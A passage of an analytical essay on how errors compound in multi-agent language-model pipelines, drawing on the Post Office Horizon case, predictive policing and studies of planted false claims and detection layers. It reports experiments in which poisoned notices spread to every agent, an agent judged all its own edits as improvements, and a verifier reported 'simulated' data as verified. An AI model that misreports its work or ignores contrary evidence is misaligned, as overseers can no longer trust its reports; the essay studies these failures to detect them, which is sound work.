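The product in the equation also assumes that messages from different agents succeed or fail independently. Under that assumption, if β = 0.37 and an agent reads four others that have all adopted the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. If the four messages repeat one source and succeed or fail together, the probability is 37%. The assumption doesn't affect the ring, where each component reads only one other, but it would matter if the planner retrieved several entries that all came from one faulty reading.

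Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far this kind of independence fails among simulated traders. Seven language models each responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, about half that level.

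Xie and colleagues ran a more direct test in six common frameworks for multi-agent systems. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the first or central agent. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth an average of 89% had, even though some of the teams included reviewers. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks, an error planted in the central supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of them. An error in the planner is therefore more dangerous than one in a later step when every later step depends on the planner.

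### Evidence that errors can fade

Other measurements suggest the opposite. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer questions in sequence, each reading the question and all earlier answers. They use the same type of equation as the retailer's. Each answer's error score is a multiple α of the previous score, plus a contribution from the question and random noise. If α is between −1 and 1, the first error's effect fades, but the score still settles above zero if the question keeps introducing new errors.

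In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. When the researchers followed individual false claims, 54.6% of the transitions from one agent to the next corrected or weakened the claim and 7.3% made it worse. Another 15.2% deleted a claim or spoiled a correct one, which may explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The improvement may come as much from the order of the models as from correction. To all six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score over the whole benchmark equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for third agents. So GPT-5.3 apparently always went first in the main benchmark, and LLaMA always went last. GPT-5.3 had the worst score and LLaMA the best, but the data can't show how LLaMA would have done without the earlier answers. The agents also made only one pass, so the ratio of 0.64 is not a loop factor.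 A pipeline could reduce an error during each pass and still restore it from memory at the start of the next.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing has a similar feedback loop. The software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers discover crime where they are sent, and their reports become the records for the next decision. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this mathematically with an urn of coloured balls.

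Suppose a police department has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day it draws a ball from an urn, sends the officer to A if the ball is red or to B if it is black, and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The proportion of red balls is therefore both the department's belief about crime in A and the probability that it sends the officer there. Ensign and colleagues make the generous assumption that an officer on patrol discovers crime at the true local rate.

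If the two areas have equal crime rates, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value rather than converging to one half. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every final proportion between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A larger starting record almost determines the final proportion. Ensign and colleagues use counts of 609 and 379 for two regions of Oakland, California. If two areas with equal crime started with those counts, the first would end up with about 62% of the patrols, give or take three points. On average, the proportion stays at its starting value. This matches a loop factor of 1, and again no step exaggerates anything.

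If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second area eventually receives all the patrols despite having only 52% of the crime. But this can take an extremely long time. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour needs about 9¹¹ black balls, or 31 billion, before the second area receives even 90% of the patrols, so for areas this similar the starting record would affect patrols for longer than any police department will exist.

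The drift was much faster in simulations using estimated drug crime rates for Oakland, which differ more between the two regions. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model shifted all patrols to the region with the higher rate, which should have received 56.7% of them. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed every day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. This should speed up the drift, since each new incident changes a small record more than a large one, though Ensign and colleagues report similar results without it. Discarding old records doesn't stop a feedback loop when the new records come from the same patrols.

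Reports from residents help because they arrive from both areas, wherever the officer is. They play the same part as till sales. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the urn, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland region about 60% of patrols, compared with the correct 56.7%. This error is much smaller than sending every patrol there, but it doesn't disappear with time.

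### Correcting for where the officer went

Ensign and colleagues remove the remaining error by correcting for how often the officer visits each area. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, the department discards 90% of the crimes the officer discovers in A and 10% of those in B. It keeps all reports from residents.

To see why this works, let p be the probability of a visit to A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates. The chance of adding a red ball is p × λ_A × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black ball is (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both contain p(1 − p), so their ratio is λ_A to λ_B regardless of the current record. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the true proportions. The filter also worked with a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although its predictions remained noisy.

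The method needs at least some visits to each area, and it assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are uneven across areas and types of crime. If officers also look harder for crime in one area than in another, correcting for the number of visits is not enough.

The correction also requires a record of the decisions that produced the data. A retailer that lost sales because of empty shelves could adjust its demand figures if it knew which days the shelves were empty, but a stored line that reads "demand 700" doesn't include that information.

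### What experiments have tested over repeated rounds

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that puts a wrong input into a pipeline with a planner, an executor, an approving checker and a memory, and then follows the error over repeated rounds. Two searches can't rule one out, but if such experiments are rare, the loop factor for a complete pipeline is still calculated rather than measured.

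In the closest study, by Wang and colleagues, agents spent ten rounds performing tasks, deriving rules from the results, and storing and reusing those rules. In one comparison, agents derived guidance for each task and either stored it or threw it away afterwards. Throwing it away led to better results in all four cases. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on simulated household tasks was 54.7% when it threw its guidance away and 26.7% when it stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was only 3.3 percentage points.

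When Llama-4-Scout stored rules and past runs together, its performance fell in later rounds, particularly on simulated science tasks. It finished at 7.2%, below the 9.4% for an agent without memory. This looks like a growing error, but Wang and colleagues did not plant a specific error and measure its size each round, and no checker approved the actions. Many different bad rules could have caused the decline.

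*Honest Lying* (2026) examines agents that write a diagnosis after each failed attempt and read it before the next. Some wrote confident but false diagnoses and kept acting on them despite contrary evidence. The memory worsened performance in some environments that the agents could solve without it. These agents show a full loop between action and memory, but they diagnose their own failures, and no separate reviewer approves the diagnoses.

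Other designs include something like a checker. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), two reviewers must both accept a lesson before the system stores it. But the reviewers see lessons retrieved from memory in the same part of the prompt as the official policy, so an old error could influence the approval of a new one. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) combines a planner, an executor, a memory of past cases and a component that judges whether an action achieved what the planner intended. That component could miss a faulty premise, because an order for 1,300 units that arrives in full achieves what the planner intended even if the order was based on an error.

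The market simulation by Ross and colleagues had a feedback loop that ran for 100 rounds through prices instead of memory. Agents traded on the current price, and their trades moved the next one. Each round they also saw a signal of the asset's true value. When agents read ordinary commentary, prices tracked the true value better than in a market of random traders. When every agent also read comments claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random market. The agents gave the signal too little weight, even though it was correct.

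The comments were new in every round, so the simulation doesn't show whether the error would have persisted after new comments stopped. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) leaves similar questions for future work, namely how false beliefs that spread between agents affect later decisions and whether agents that revise their own memory reinforce those beliefs. An experiment on the retailer's pipeline could address both questions by planting an error of 300, repairing the feed, and recording the stored estimate after every round. It would be run once with till sales as evidence and once with shipments.

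## Why each step looks justified

The retailer has 300 units that nobody wants to buy, but an auditor who examined its planner, executor, checker and memory one at a time would probably pass all four, because each did its own job correctly.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that this can happen without a failure by any agent has three premises:

1. Each agent's test is whether its output follows from its input.
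2. In a closed loop, those inputs derive from the same record.
3. No agent compares the record with the world.

Therefore, every agent can pass its own test while the decision is wrong.

Two shops could both have records showing demand of 1,300 units, when customers want 1,300 in the first shop and 1,000 in the second. The agents in both shops receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs, so a test that looks only at inputs and outputs must give the same result in both. If the agents pass in the first shop, where the order is right, they also pass in the second, where it is wrong. For the same reason, the checker's approval is no evidence about demand.

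The conclusion covers only what can happen, not how often it happens or how long the error lasts. The error's duration depends on the loop factor.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Even if premise 2 is false because new evidence arrives from outside, the order can still be wrong as long as no agent uses that evidence. Premise 2 mainly explains why an agent is unlikely to find the error by accident.

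### Contrary evidence that agents leave unused

One objection is to premise 2. Real pipelines are rarely closed to outside information. Eventually a storeroom fills up, a search comes back empty or a customer complains, and agents then have inputs that do not derive from the faulty record.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. Anthropic's model Claude annotated the runs using a written protocol, with a separate instance reading each run's full log. Each instance recorded the origin, which is the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom, which is the step where the wrong result came out or the run ended. It also recorded whether anything before the symptom contradicted the error.

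Of the 95 runs, 88 came from a public collection called Who&When. In those, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, or about two thirds of the run, and the longest was 126 steps.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on it in seven of those runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

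The table separates the two systems in Who&When. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of named experts. The last row covers a few runs from a second collection.

| System | Failed runs | Contrary evidence present | Problem flagged | Median steps from origin to symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
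| Magentic-One | 29 | 90% | 41% | 18 |
| CaptainAgent | 59 | 64% | 25% | 5 |
| Mixed | 7 | 57% | 29% | not comparable |

Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the seven runs in which agents acted on the evidence came from each system, but the totals set a lower limit on each system's failures in which no agent did. Even if all seven were Magentic-One runs, 19 of its 29 failures (66%) contained evidence that no agent acted on. For CaptainAgent, the same calculation gives at least 31 of 59 (53%).

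Magentic-One flagged problems more often because its orchestrator keeps a progress ledger that detects loops. This helped little because the new plans usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop. A retailer's planner could similarly respond to a full storeroom by renting more space, without revisiting the belief that led it to overfill the storeroom.

Every run in the sample failed, so these figures can't show how often contrary evidence prevents a run from failing, though there are signs that it sometimes does. People had already labelled a "decisive" mistake in each Who&When run. In 11 runs the annotator placed the origin after the labelled mistake, usually because the agents had repaired that mistake and a different one caused the failure.

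Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, and no response fully removed the error. This result is close to true by definition, because an error that had been removed would normally not have reached the final failure, and the annotator would not have recorded it as the failure's origin.

The annotator also knew that each run had failed, so hindsight may have made the contrary evidence look clearer than it was at the time. Wang and colleagues have not yet compared the annotator's judgements about evidence with those of human annotators.

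Still, the objection seems right about premise 2, but it doesn't seem to defeat the conclusion. Contrary evidence reached most of these pipelines, and the agents failed to use it. The runs were single tasks with no memory to carry results into later rounds. A pipeline that also stores the error would give its agents one more reason to believe it.

### Results that agree with a bad decision

Premise 3 is open to a different objection. Even if no agent sets out to check the record, someone will look at the results, and a wrong forecast won't match what happened, so the record is still compared with the world.

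This works well when the result does not depend on the prediction, but it can fail when acting on the prediction changes the result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its example, a bank predicts an elevated risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and increases the risk of default.

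They distinguish two ways a model can be best. Let D(θ) be the data that arise when the bank uses model θ.

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that its own use produces. In symbols, θ is stable if it minimises error(θ′, D(θ)) over all models θ′.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is evaluated on the data that *that* model would produce. It minimises error(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

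A stability test compares models on the same fixed data, while an optimality test lets the data change with each model. A bank that retrains on its own loan history is testing for stability.

Suppose the bank makes a single prediction, p, for a group of similar applicants. If it predicted no defaults and charged its basic rate, 6% would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 0.4 points to actual defaults:

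actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × p

If the bank starts by predicting that 20% of borrowers will default, 14% do. It lowers its prediction to 14%, and 11.6% of the next group default. As the bank keeps updating its prediction this way, the default rate falls to 10.6% and then approaches 10%. A prediction of 10% is stable because it produces a default rate of exactly 10%.

It isn't optimal. Error here is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0.

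| Prediction | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (stable) | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0% (optimal) | 6% | 0.06 |

The optimal prediction has a lower error than the stable one because fewer people default and individual outcomes are easier to predict. But it misses the default rate by six points, while the stable prediction matches it exactly, so a manager who compared predicted with actual default rates would choose the stable model. The bank's data would give the manager no reason to reconsider, since no borrower was ever charged the basic rate. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the data that a stable predictor induces cannot disprove that the predictor is optimal.

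"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. A bank that charged nothing for risk might lose money.

The objection is stronger when predictions have little effect on outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model, and that every stable model is close to an optimal one, if the error measure meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Without such conditions, neither result is guaranteed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and one in which methods that look for stable models end up at the model with the highest error. These are mathematical examples, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is among real lenders.

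Some performative predictions also make themselves visibly wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers predictions whose effects make them inaccurate as well as self-fulfilling ones. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on one road could send enough drivers elsewhere to leave that road empty, and anyone watching it would see that the forecast was wrong.

A retailer that records shipments as demand also sees its forecast confirmed, but a clerk could expose the error by counting customers who leave without what they wanted. An outside measurement would match the bank's prediction, because its borrowers really do default at 10%. Strictly speaking, the bank's state isn't corrupted, since its record is accurate. But the bank hasn't observed how often these borrowers would default at a lower interest rate, and it can find out only by offering some applicants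 that lower rate.

### Responsibility when no local rule was broken

A third objection is that the failure is ordinary negligence by one component. It disputes premise 1 by rejecting the test. On this view, a competent buyer would have noticed the full storeroom, so an agent that ordered 1,300 more units was careless, whatever its own narrow test showed.

The 95 failed runs give this objection some support. The annotator traced 75 of them (79%) to an agent whose output did not follow from its input: 40 to a wrong decision made with adequate information, 25 to a fabrication, and 10 to a misread or dropped observation. In only four runs was the original brief defective in a way the agent could not have known. The outcome described in the argument's conclusion is possible, but most failures in this sample started with a recognisable mistake.

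It is harder to decide *which* component was negligent. The human labels in Who&When mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while the annotator looked for the step where the error entered. Both criteria are reasonable, but they picked out the same step in 40 of 88 runs. In 37 others the error entered before the labelled step, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it.

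A label can also make one agent look more culpable than it was. The annotator labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", which suggests a careless verifier, but in six of them the error began with a corrupted handoff. A verifier that receives a corrupted handoff can check an answer properly and still approve the solution to the wrong task.

People sometimes blamed an agent for a failure that no agent produced. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the software around the agents then printed a final answer that none of them had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of these failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web surfer. Wang and colleagues found this with an automatic text search, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The blamed agents may have made earlier mistakes,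 but correcting those would not have prevented the crash.

No single component at the retailer stands out as negligent. Although no agent broke a rule, the planner could have asked for a count at the door, the checker could have refused an order based on an unverified forecast, and the memory could have kept the source of the figure. Any of these might have prevented the next bad order, but none was part of an agent's job.

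Investigators are more likely to find the fault by examining how people assigned tasks to the components. Those people decided what each component would check, but they didn't assign any component to compare the pipeline's state with the real world. No log records this omission as a step, so an investigator who searches the log for a faulty step will miss it.

Whether the designers deserve blame depends on what they knew or should have known. Leaving a reliable sales feed unchecked may be reasonable, at least until store managers start reporting full storerooms. After that it is much harder to excuse, even though no component has changed. The duty to put things right doesn't depend on blame, so the retailer owes its supplier for 1,300 units no matter who was at fault.

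### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is the accounting system that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It involved no language models. According to *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court decision on the system's reliability, Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, compared these amounts with what was actually there.

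Some bugs in Horizon could show a loss that had not occurred. In 2000, for example, a sub-postmaster moved £9,250 out of a till while Horizon was moving that till's accounts into the next period. The branch's receipts and payments then differed by £18,500, and she accepted a discrepancy of £9,250 when she closed the period. The Post Office argued that the differences later cancelled out, but Fraser held that this was still a bug that could affect branch accounts.

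A sub-postmaster could cover a shortfall from personal funds. The branch's cash then matched Horizon's figure, so the next period began in balance, as if the figure had been right. Sub-postmasters also signed off their accounts at the end of a period, which recorded that they had accepted the balance but didn't verify Horizon's calculation.

The Post Office treated the shortfalls as real. It relied on Horizon's data to hold sub-postmasters liable under their contracts and, between 2000 and 2013, to prosecute people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025). Other authorities brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist.

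The four roles fit the case loosely.

| Role | Closest counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Staff who decided to demand repayment or prosecute | They could ask for other evidence |
| Executor | Staff and lawyers who recovered money and brought cases | The people they pursued could dispute the figures |
| Checker | Branch balancing, Fujitsu's support teams, the courts | These were separate bodies with different duties |
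| Memory | Horizon's transaction data and branch accounts | New bugs could add errors without any feedback |

The last row matters most for the idea of a loop. The retailer's false figure causes the next false figure, whereas a Horizon bug could create a new shortfall in a branch whose previous accounts were perfect. In the Horizon case, it was mainly the belief that the system was right that fed back as input. In July 2016 the Post Office's solicitors wrote that investigations had "consistently pointed towards human error or dishonest conduct in branches". Any of those investigations that had relied on Horizon's data could not provide independent support for it.

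Incident records from Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, show how such conclusions could accumulate. In 2010 a sub-postmaster reported a loss of £80. Fujitsu's second-line support could find no user error, and the branch's report did not show corrections more than 40 days old. A support worker noted that archived data would be needed, but Fraser saw no evidence that anyone requested it. Fujitsu closed the incident as "no fault in product", a description Fraser found misleading. To anyone who later counted closed incidents, it would have looked like further evidence that Horizon worked.

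Premise 3, as stated, is false here, because sub-postmasters compared the record with the world every time they counted the cash. A shortfall meant that the two disagreed, and the Post Office generally resolved the disagreement in favour of the record. A cash count alone cannot show whether money is missing or the balance is wrong, because both look the same. Telling them apart takes a third source, such as the records of the bank or company whose product the branch sold. The premise needs rewording to allow agents to compare the record with the world, as long as no comparison leads them to correct the record. That version also covers the 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on.

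Lottery sales show how a missing link between two records could look like carelessness. The lottery terminals belonged to a different company, Camelot, and their sales figures did not pass into Horizon electronically. The Post Office issued lottery corrections worth about £22.8 million in 2007 and less than £1 million in 2012, when it automated the transfer. Fraser concluded that automating the transfer remedied a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with excessive carelessness by sub-postmasters. The totals alone don't establish this, since they had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011. The project's documents are better evidence, because they describe its purpose as automating the transfer to avoid "non compliance issues".

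The negligence objection is strongest in this case. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. Sub-postmasters complained almost from the start. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point response to published criticisms of Horizon, but later that day a senior colleague told the staff involved to "stand down". The surviving emails are heavily redacted, and Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for this decision.

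These people had evidence against the false record, or could have obtained it, so not every step in the Horizon case was justified. The case shows how steps can look justified to people who see only the record. A court that received a set of accounts and an assurance that the system was wholly reliable could reason carefully from both and convict an innocent person.

The case also shows how repayments can hide an error. Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) argues that the Post Office did not question the millions it received from sub-postmasters and "just noted the profit". Freeths represented the sub-postmasters in court, so this is one side's account, but the Post Office did have less financial incentive to investigate than the retailer. Surplus stock costs the retailer money, whereas a false shortfall cost the Post Office nothing at the time if someone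 else repaid it.

Who was responsible for what is still undecided. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry describes the behaviour of both institutions, and of individuals connected with them, as "wholly unacceptable", but the law bars it from determining civil or criminal liability. In July its chair, Williams (2026), reported in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion and that he was sending warning letters to those he intends to criticise. Police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and needed more staff to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

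By 30 September 2026, claimants had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. More than 14,000 people had been paid before anyone had established which individuals should be held accountable for the reported losses, which had never happened.

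## Detecting a corrupted state

Two shops can have identical records but different true demand, so a detector that uses only the record cannot reliably distinguish a true figure from a false one. It needs information from a source other than the record, such as a count of the units on the shelves.

Some corrupted records contradict themselves. If the retailer's memory held "demand 1,300" next to a till total of 1,000, a program could detect the conflict without a new measurement, but it couldn't determine which figure was wrong. A closed loop also tends to remove such conflicts, because each round's entries derive from earlier ones.

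### A test with three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) measured how much outside information helps an evaluator. An agent edited a web application's signup pages to attract more signups. After each edit, an evaluator accepted the new version or restored the previous one. A simulation generated signups based on four features of the pages: a clear button, page size, number of steps and text length. It ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach.

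Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- The agent itself accepted an edit if it believed the edit was an improvement, which it claimed every time.
- A model judge, stronger than the agent, read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the signup numbers. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
- An external check accepted an edit only if simulated signups rose.

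The agent's model, tools, task and six-cycle budget stayed the same. Each evaluator had three runs, for a total of nine runs and 54 cycles. The signup columns below show averages, and the starting average was 33.3.

| Evaluator | Accepted edits with no real gain | Share of no-gain edits accepted | Share of real improvements accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent itself | 56% | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
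| Model judge | 44% | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External check | 0% | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The external check scores perfectly by definition, because it accepts exactly those edits that raise signups, so only the results for the other two evaluators are informative. In one run in which the agent judged itself, it logged six improvements, but signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles and then fell to 91 as the agent added testimonials and similar material.

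The judge's 44% comes from very few edits. The reported rates are consistent with the judge accepting four of ten edits that brought no gain and five of eight real improvements. The judge was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to accept a real improvement as an edit with no gain, and with only 18 edits, even that difference could be due to chance.

Park and Choi attribute the judge's mistakes to missing information rather than poor judgement. In one case, it accepted a restyled page as clean and easy to use, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy. The judge could measure the page's size, but the files contained no information about how strongly the simulated users would respond to it.

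A second task supports this explanation. Success on this task meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps. In another nine runs, the judge accepted no useless edits, while half of the edits that the agent accepted based only on its own assessment were useless.

The external check also gave the agent the signup numbers, which could have helped it write better edits. Park and Choi therefore did three more runs in which the check returned only an accept-or-reject verdict. Final signups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with the numbers, so most of the benefit seems to come from the verdict.

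This is a small pilot with one open-ended task and one agent model. The size of the effect depends on how the simulation weights the four features, and the simulation returns results instantly and without noise. Park and Choi also changed their main measure. Their draft plan counted only accepted edits that left signups exactly unchanged. By that definition all three evaluators score zero, because every accepted edit on the signup task that didn't increase signups reduced them. Including harmful edits is sensible, and Park and Choi disclose the change, but the main result depends on including them.

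The judge also had less information than a real company could provide. With results from past experiments on the same website, it might have learned that heavy pages lose signups. Those results would also be outside measurements, though older.

### How long a sampled count can miss the error

Suppose the retailer records shipments as demand and so orders 300 surplus units every week. Its books show no leftover stock, but the surplus units are in the storeroom. A full count would reveal them immediately. A partial count is cheaper but has, say, a 0.2 probability of exposing the error each week.

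If the weeks are independent, the probability of missing the error for n weeks is 0.8ⁿ. After five weeks this is 33%. For a 95% chance of detection, 0.8ⁿ must fall to 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.8 = 13.4

The retailer therefore needs 14 weeks, by which time it may have ordered 4,200 surplus units, more than four weeks of sales. The average wait is only five weeks, so a manager who plans for the average will sometimes underestimate the wait.

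| Chance of exposure per week | Still missed after 5 weeks | Weeks for 95% detection | Surplus units ordered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 29 | 8,700 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 14 | 4,200 |
| 0.4 | 8% | 6 | 1,800 |
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 2 | 600 |

How the clerk chooses what to count matters as much as how often the clerk counts. Suppose the storeroom has five aisles, the surplus is in one of them, and the clerk counts one aisle a week. If the clerk picks the aisle at random, the table's second row applies. If the clerk works through the aisles in order, the clerk finds the surplus within five weeks with the same effort. A clerk who always counts the aisle nearest the door may never find it. Random selection is mainly useful when someone might move stock to avoid a count.

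A constant 0.2 probably understates the chance of detection, because a growing pile of boxes gets harder to overlook. Slow detection also does less harm if the error fades. When the planner uses till sales and the error shrinks by a fifth each week, 14 orders add about 1,430 surplus units instead of 4,200.

However, a stock count, like till sales, cannot show unmet demand. If the planner orders only 700 units, the shelf ends up empty and the books show zero, so the count matches a record that is wrong by 300.

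### False alarms and faulty outside sources

Outside measurements also contain errors, so the retailer has to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. Suppose clerks measure demand for 1,000 products, each with an average true demand of 1,000 units a week. Ten of the stored figures are 300 units too high and the rest are correct. Weekly demand has a standard deviation of 100 units and the clerks' counting errors have a standard deviation of 50, so the gap between count and record has a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112. If both are normally distributed, the expected results are as follows.

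| Alarm if the gap exceeds | False alarms among 990 correct figures | Errors found among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 224 units in one week | 45 | 7.5 |
| 335 units in one week | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 168 units averaged over four weeks | 2.7 | 9.9 |

At the lowest single-week threshold, about six in seven alarms are false, and staff may soon stop investigating them. The higher threshold avoids this but misses most of the errors. Averaging over four weeks does much better on both false alarms and missed errors, but by then the retailer has ordered 1,200 surplus units of each affected product. Park and Choi acknowledge a similar problem with their external check, where a rule that accepts only measured gains can reject true improvements when real measurements are noisy.

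Averaging doesn't help if the outside source is wrong in the same direction every time. If the shop has two doors and the clerk watches only one, the count will be far too low every week, and averaging four weeks of counts will only make the wrong figure look more certain. A retailer that always trusted the clerk over the record would replace 990 correct figures with false ones. As with the Horizon shortfalls, finding out whether the clerk or the record is wrong requires a third source, such as supplier returns or a recount by someone who doesn't know the expected figure.

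A source can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In Park and Choi's experiment, one edit removed the step in which users verify their email addresses, and signups rose by seven. The judge rejected the edit because it would only add unverified signups. Park and Choi count that rejection as a mistake, but a company that wanted real customers might well have rejected the edit too.

### Tracing approvals to their origins

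Provenance lets an auditor detect false corroboration. The auditor can trace each stored entry and approval behind an order to its original source, then count the sources instead of the entries.

Tracing can show that a claim is poorly supported, but not that it is false, since a single feed may be accurate. It can also make the support look stronger than it is. A till system and a stock system look like two sources, but both can contain the same error if they take their product codes from the same faulty catalogue.

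Zhu and colleagues, who altered agents' memories by hand, propose storing each fact with a pointer to the evidence that established it. An agent that had cleared its conversation history could then retrieve the evidence and recheck the fact. This would expose entries that someone altered after storage, but not the retailer's error if the pointer led back to the feed that counted 300 sales twice.

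Logs of what an agent read are also less informative than they seem. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a test in which agents never read a planted entry through their memory tool because the tool had no access to it. Someone who didn't know this could have mistaken the lack of reads for caution.

### Checking each message for new claims

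Xie and colleagues, who modelled how claims spread between agents, also built a layer that traces claims while the agents work. It intercepts each message before the next agent receives it:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into minimal claims that can be true or false on their own.
2. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. A claim is green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
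3. Depending on the mode, the layer verifies none of the yellow claims, only those from influential agents, or all of them. For this it searches a knowledge base and asks GPT-4o-mini to judge the evidence.
4. The layer passes on green claims, marks unresolved yellow ones as uncertain, and returns red ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite.

The layer keeps a graph of the claims, with their sources, times and links to claims that support or contradict them. Investigators can also build this graph from old logs to find where a false claim entered.

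To test the layer, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim per run in three agent frameworks. They presented the claim plainly, as company policy or as a security warning. The design calls for 1,080 runs in each mode. They measured computation in tokens, the small units of text that models process.

| Method | Final output free of the claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable, clean output | Seconds |
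|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Layer, no yellow claims verified | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, influential agents verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, all yellow claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Xie and colleagues summarise this as preventing final infection in at least 89% of runs, but that is an average over frameworks and wordings, and some settings did worse. In LangGraph, the fastest mode kept the claim out of only 58.3% of final outputs when it was presented as company policy. When it was presented as a security warning, all three modes reached 76.7%, so the extra verification did not help in that case.

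The column for usable outputs matters because a detector can prevent errors by keeping the system from completing its task. AGrail, an existing tool that Xie and colleagues adapted to screen whole messages, kept the false claim out of 79% of outputs, but only 11% of runs ended with a clean, usable output. Detection alone achieved little. When the researchers removed the layer's ability to block or return claims, 3.1% of outputs were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

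In a separate test, the small screening model wrongly passed 2.3% of unsupported claims, which matches one claim in 44. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 20.5%, or nine in 44. This result is not reassuring, because GPT-4o-mini performs the layer's final verification, although it may do better there with retrieved evidence.

A greater limitation is that the layer needs reliable facts to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, so their results show how well the layer works when someone has already collected those facts. The retailer has no such collection for next week's demand. If the layer had confirmed the corrupted claim "demand 1,300" based on the sales feed, it would label every repetition of it green. A message reporting the clerk's count of 1,000 would contradict the confirmed claim, so the layer would label it red and block it, even though the message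 could have corrected the error.

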